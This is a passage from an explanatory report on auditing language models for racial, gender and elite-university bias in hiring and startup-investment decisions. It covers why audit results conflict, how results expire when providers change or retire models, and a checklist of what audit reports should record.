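| Reasoning | Written out before each decision | Off, except in one model that did not allow it |

Sample size doesn't easily explain the disagreement. In hiring decisions, the audit found a gap of −0.2 percentage points between Black and white applicants (interval −0.5 to 0.2), far from the 3 to 5 points found in the search. But each racial group received only 600 of these decisions, from 12 résumés, ten names and five models, so a gap of 0.2 points is about one decision. If most of the 12 résumés were clearly strong or clearly weak, the name had little chance of changing the decision. In the search, between 5% and 20% of pairs flipped, which suggests that its larger collection contained more borderline cases.

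Reasoning is an unlikely explanation. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the advantage of Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The intervals overlap, but the drop suggests that turning reasoning off should have made an effect easier to find. The edits can't be the full explanation either, because the search found shifts of about 3 points in hiring with some edits that changed only the name.

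The newer models may be less biased, but not all recent models are neutral. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups. In every run, including those with models released in 2026, they offered more to female founders on average. The test changed pronouns as well as names, and it measured amounts of money, which can reveal a preference even when the yes-or-no decision stays the same. GPT-4.1, for example, agreed to invest in every founder, so only the amounts could show a preference.

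The prompts and the applications are therefore the most likely explanations, though nobody has tested them directly. Karvonen and Marks's results also suggest that a more realistic prompt can widen the gaps.

To separate the explanations, researchers could run both groups of models on both sets of materials. If only the 2025 models showed an effect on the search's materials, the likely cause would be the models. If both groups showed an effect on those materials and neither did on the audit's, the likely cause would be the materials or prompts. Researchers could then change one feature at a time, such as reasoning or explicit mentions of race. They would need to run GPT-4.1, one of the seven models in the search, before 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut it down. They can keep running the Gemma and QwQ models, whose weights are public.

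### How an audit expires

Facchini's study measured how long an audit's result stays true. Each model received a short startup pitch and a founder's name and university, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders varied in sex, origin and whether they had attended an elite university, such as Harvard rather than the University of Utah. An advantage for elite graduates may be justified, but it was large enough to track over time. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

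Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Its advantage for elite graduates had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Its original advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names over white Americans had disappeared.

A joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). When Facchini tested the effects separately, allowing for differences between the 36 names and for multiple testing, no single change was significant. There is therefore good evidence that the model behaved differently, but the tests don't identify which preference changed. A repeat five weeks later gave almost the same advantage for elite graduates as in September 2026 (0.38). But with only one repeat, Facchini could not estimate how much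 results normally vary between runs.

The cause is also unknown. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain the change. The provider may have changed the hardware or settings used to run the model, or served a different model under the same name. The records of the 2025 calls don't identify the model that answered.

Replacing a model can move a bias to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported an improvement.

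### When to audit again and what to record

New York's rules let an employer rely on an audit for a year, but no notice period that Facchini examined was longer than six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although both had promised six in their policies. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026 and announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

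Facchini recommends a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical fingerprint that some providers return with each answer. A company should also repeat the audit when it changes its own prompt, answer format or reasoning setting, because the September audit and the option swaps show how much the format can matter.

Some changes come without notice, so a company also needs regular checks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that accumulates evidence of a change in behaviour while limiting the risk of false alarms. The auditor chooses how much change to tolerate. In trials on toxicity and translation quality, the test detected changes with hundreds of prompts. That makes it a practical way to decide when to run a full audit, but detecting a shift of 3 percentage points in hiring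 decisions could require far more cases.

The report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit and tell a change in the model from a change in the test:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model name requested, the version and fingerprint returned, and the date of each call | Nobody can establish which model the result describes |
| The exact prompts, answer order, temperature and reasoning setting | A change in the test looks like a change in the model |
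| Both the decision and any score or amount, with its scale and rounding rules | A bias that moves from one to the other looks like an improvement |
| The planned tests, the smallest detectable effects and any data added later | Readers may take a weak test for evidence of fairness |
| Every raw answer and the rule for interpreting it | Discarded answers can distort the comparison |

Even a complete version record may not show every change. The advantage Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model name and the version it returned stayed the same. Facchini can't tell whether the provider changed something or the model varies that much between runs.

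Raw answers matter because unreadable answers may be more common for some groups than for others. In Facchini's October run, 162 of Claude's answers did not follow the required format, and the rate was higher for founders with minority names (0.73% against 0.27%). Facchini recovered all of them with a fixed rule. Discarding them would have removed a larger share of the answers about minority founders.
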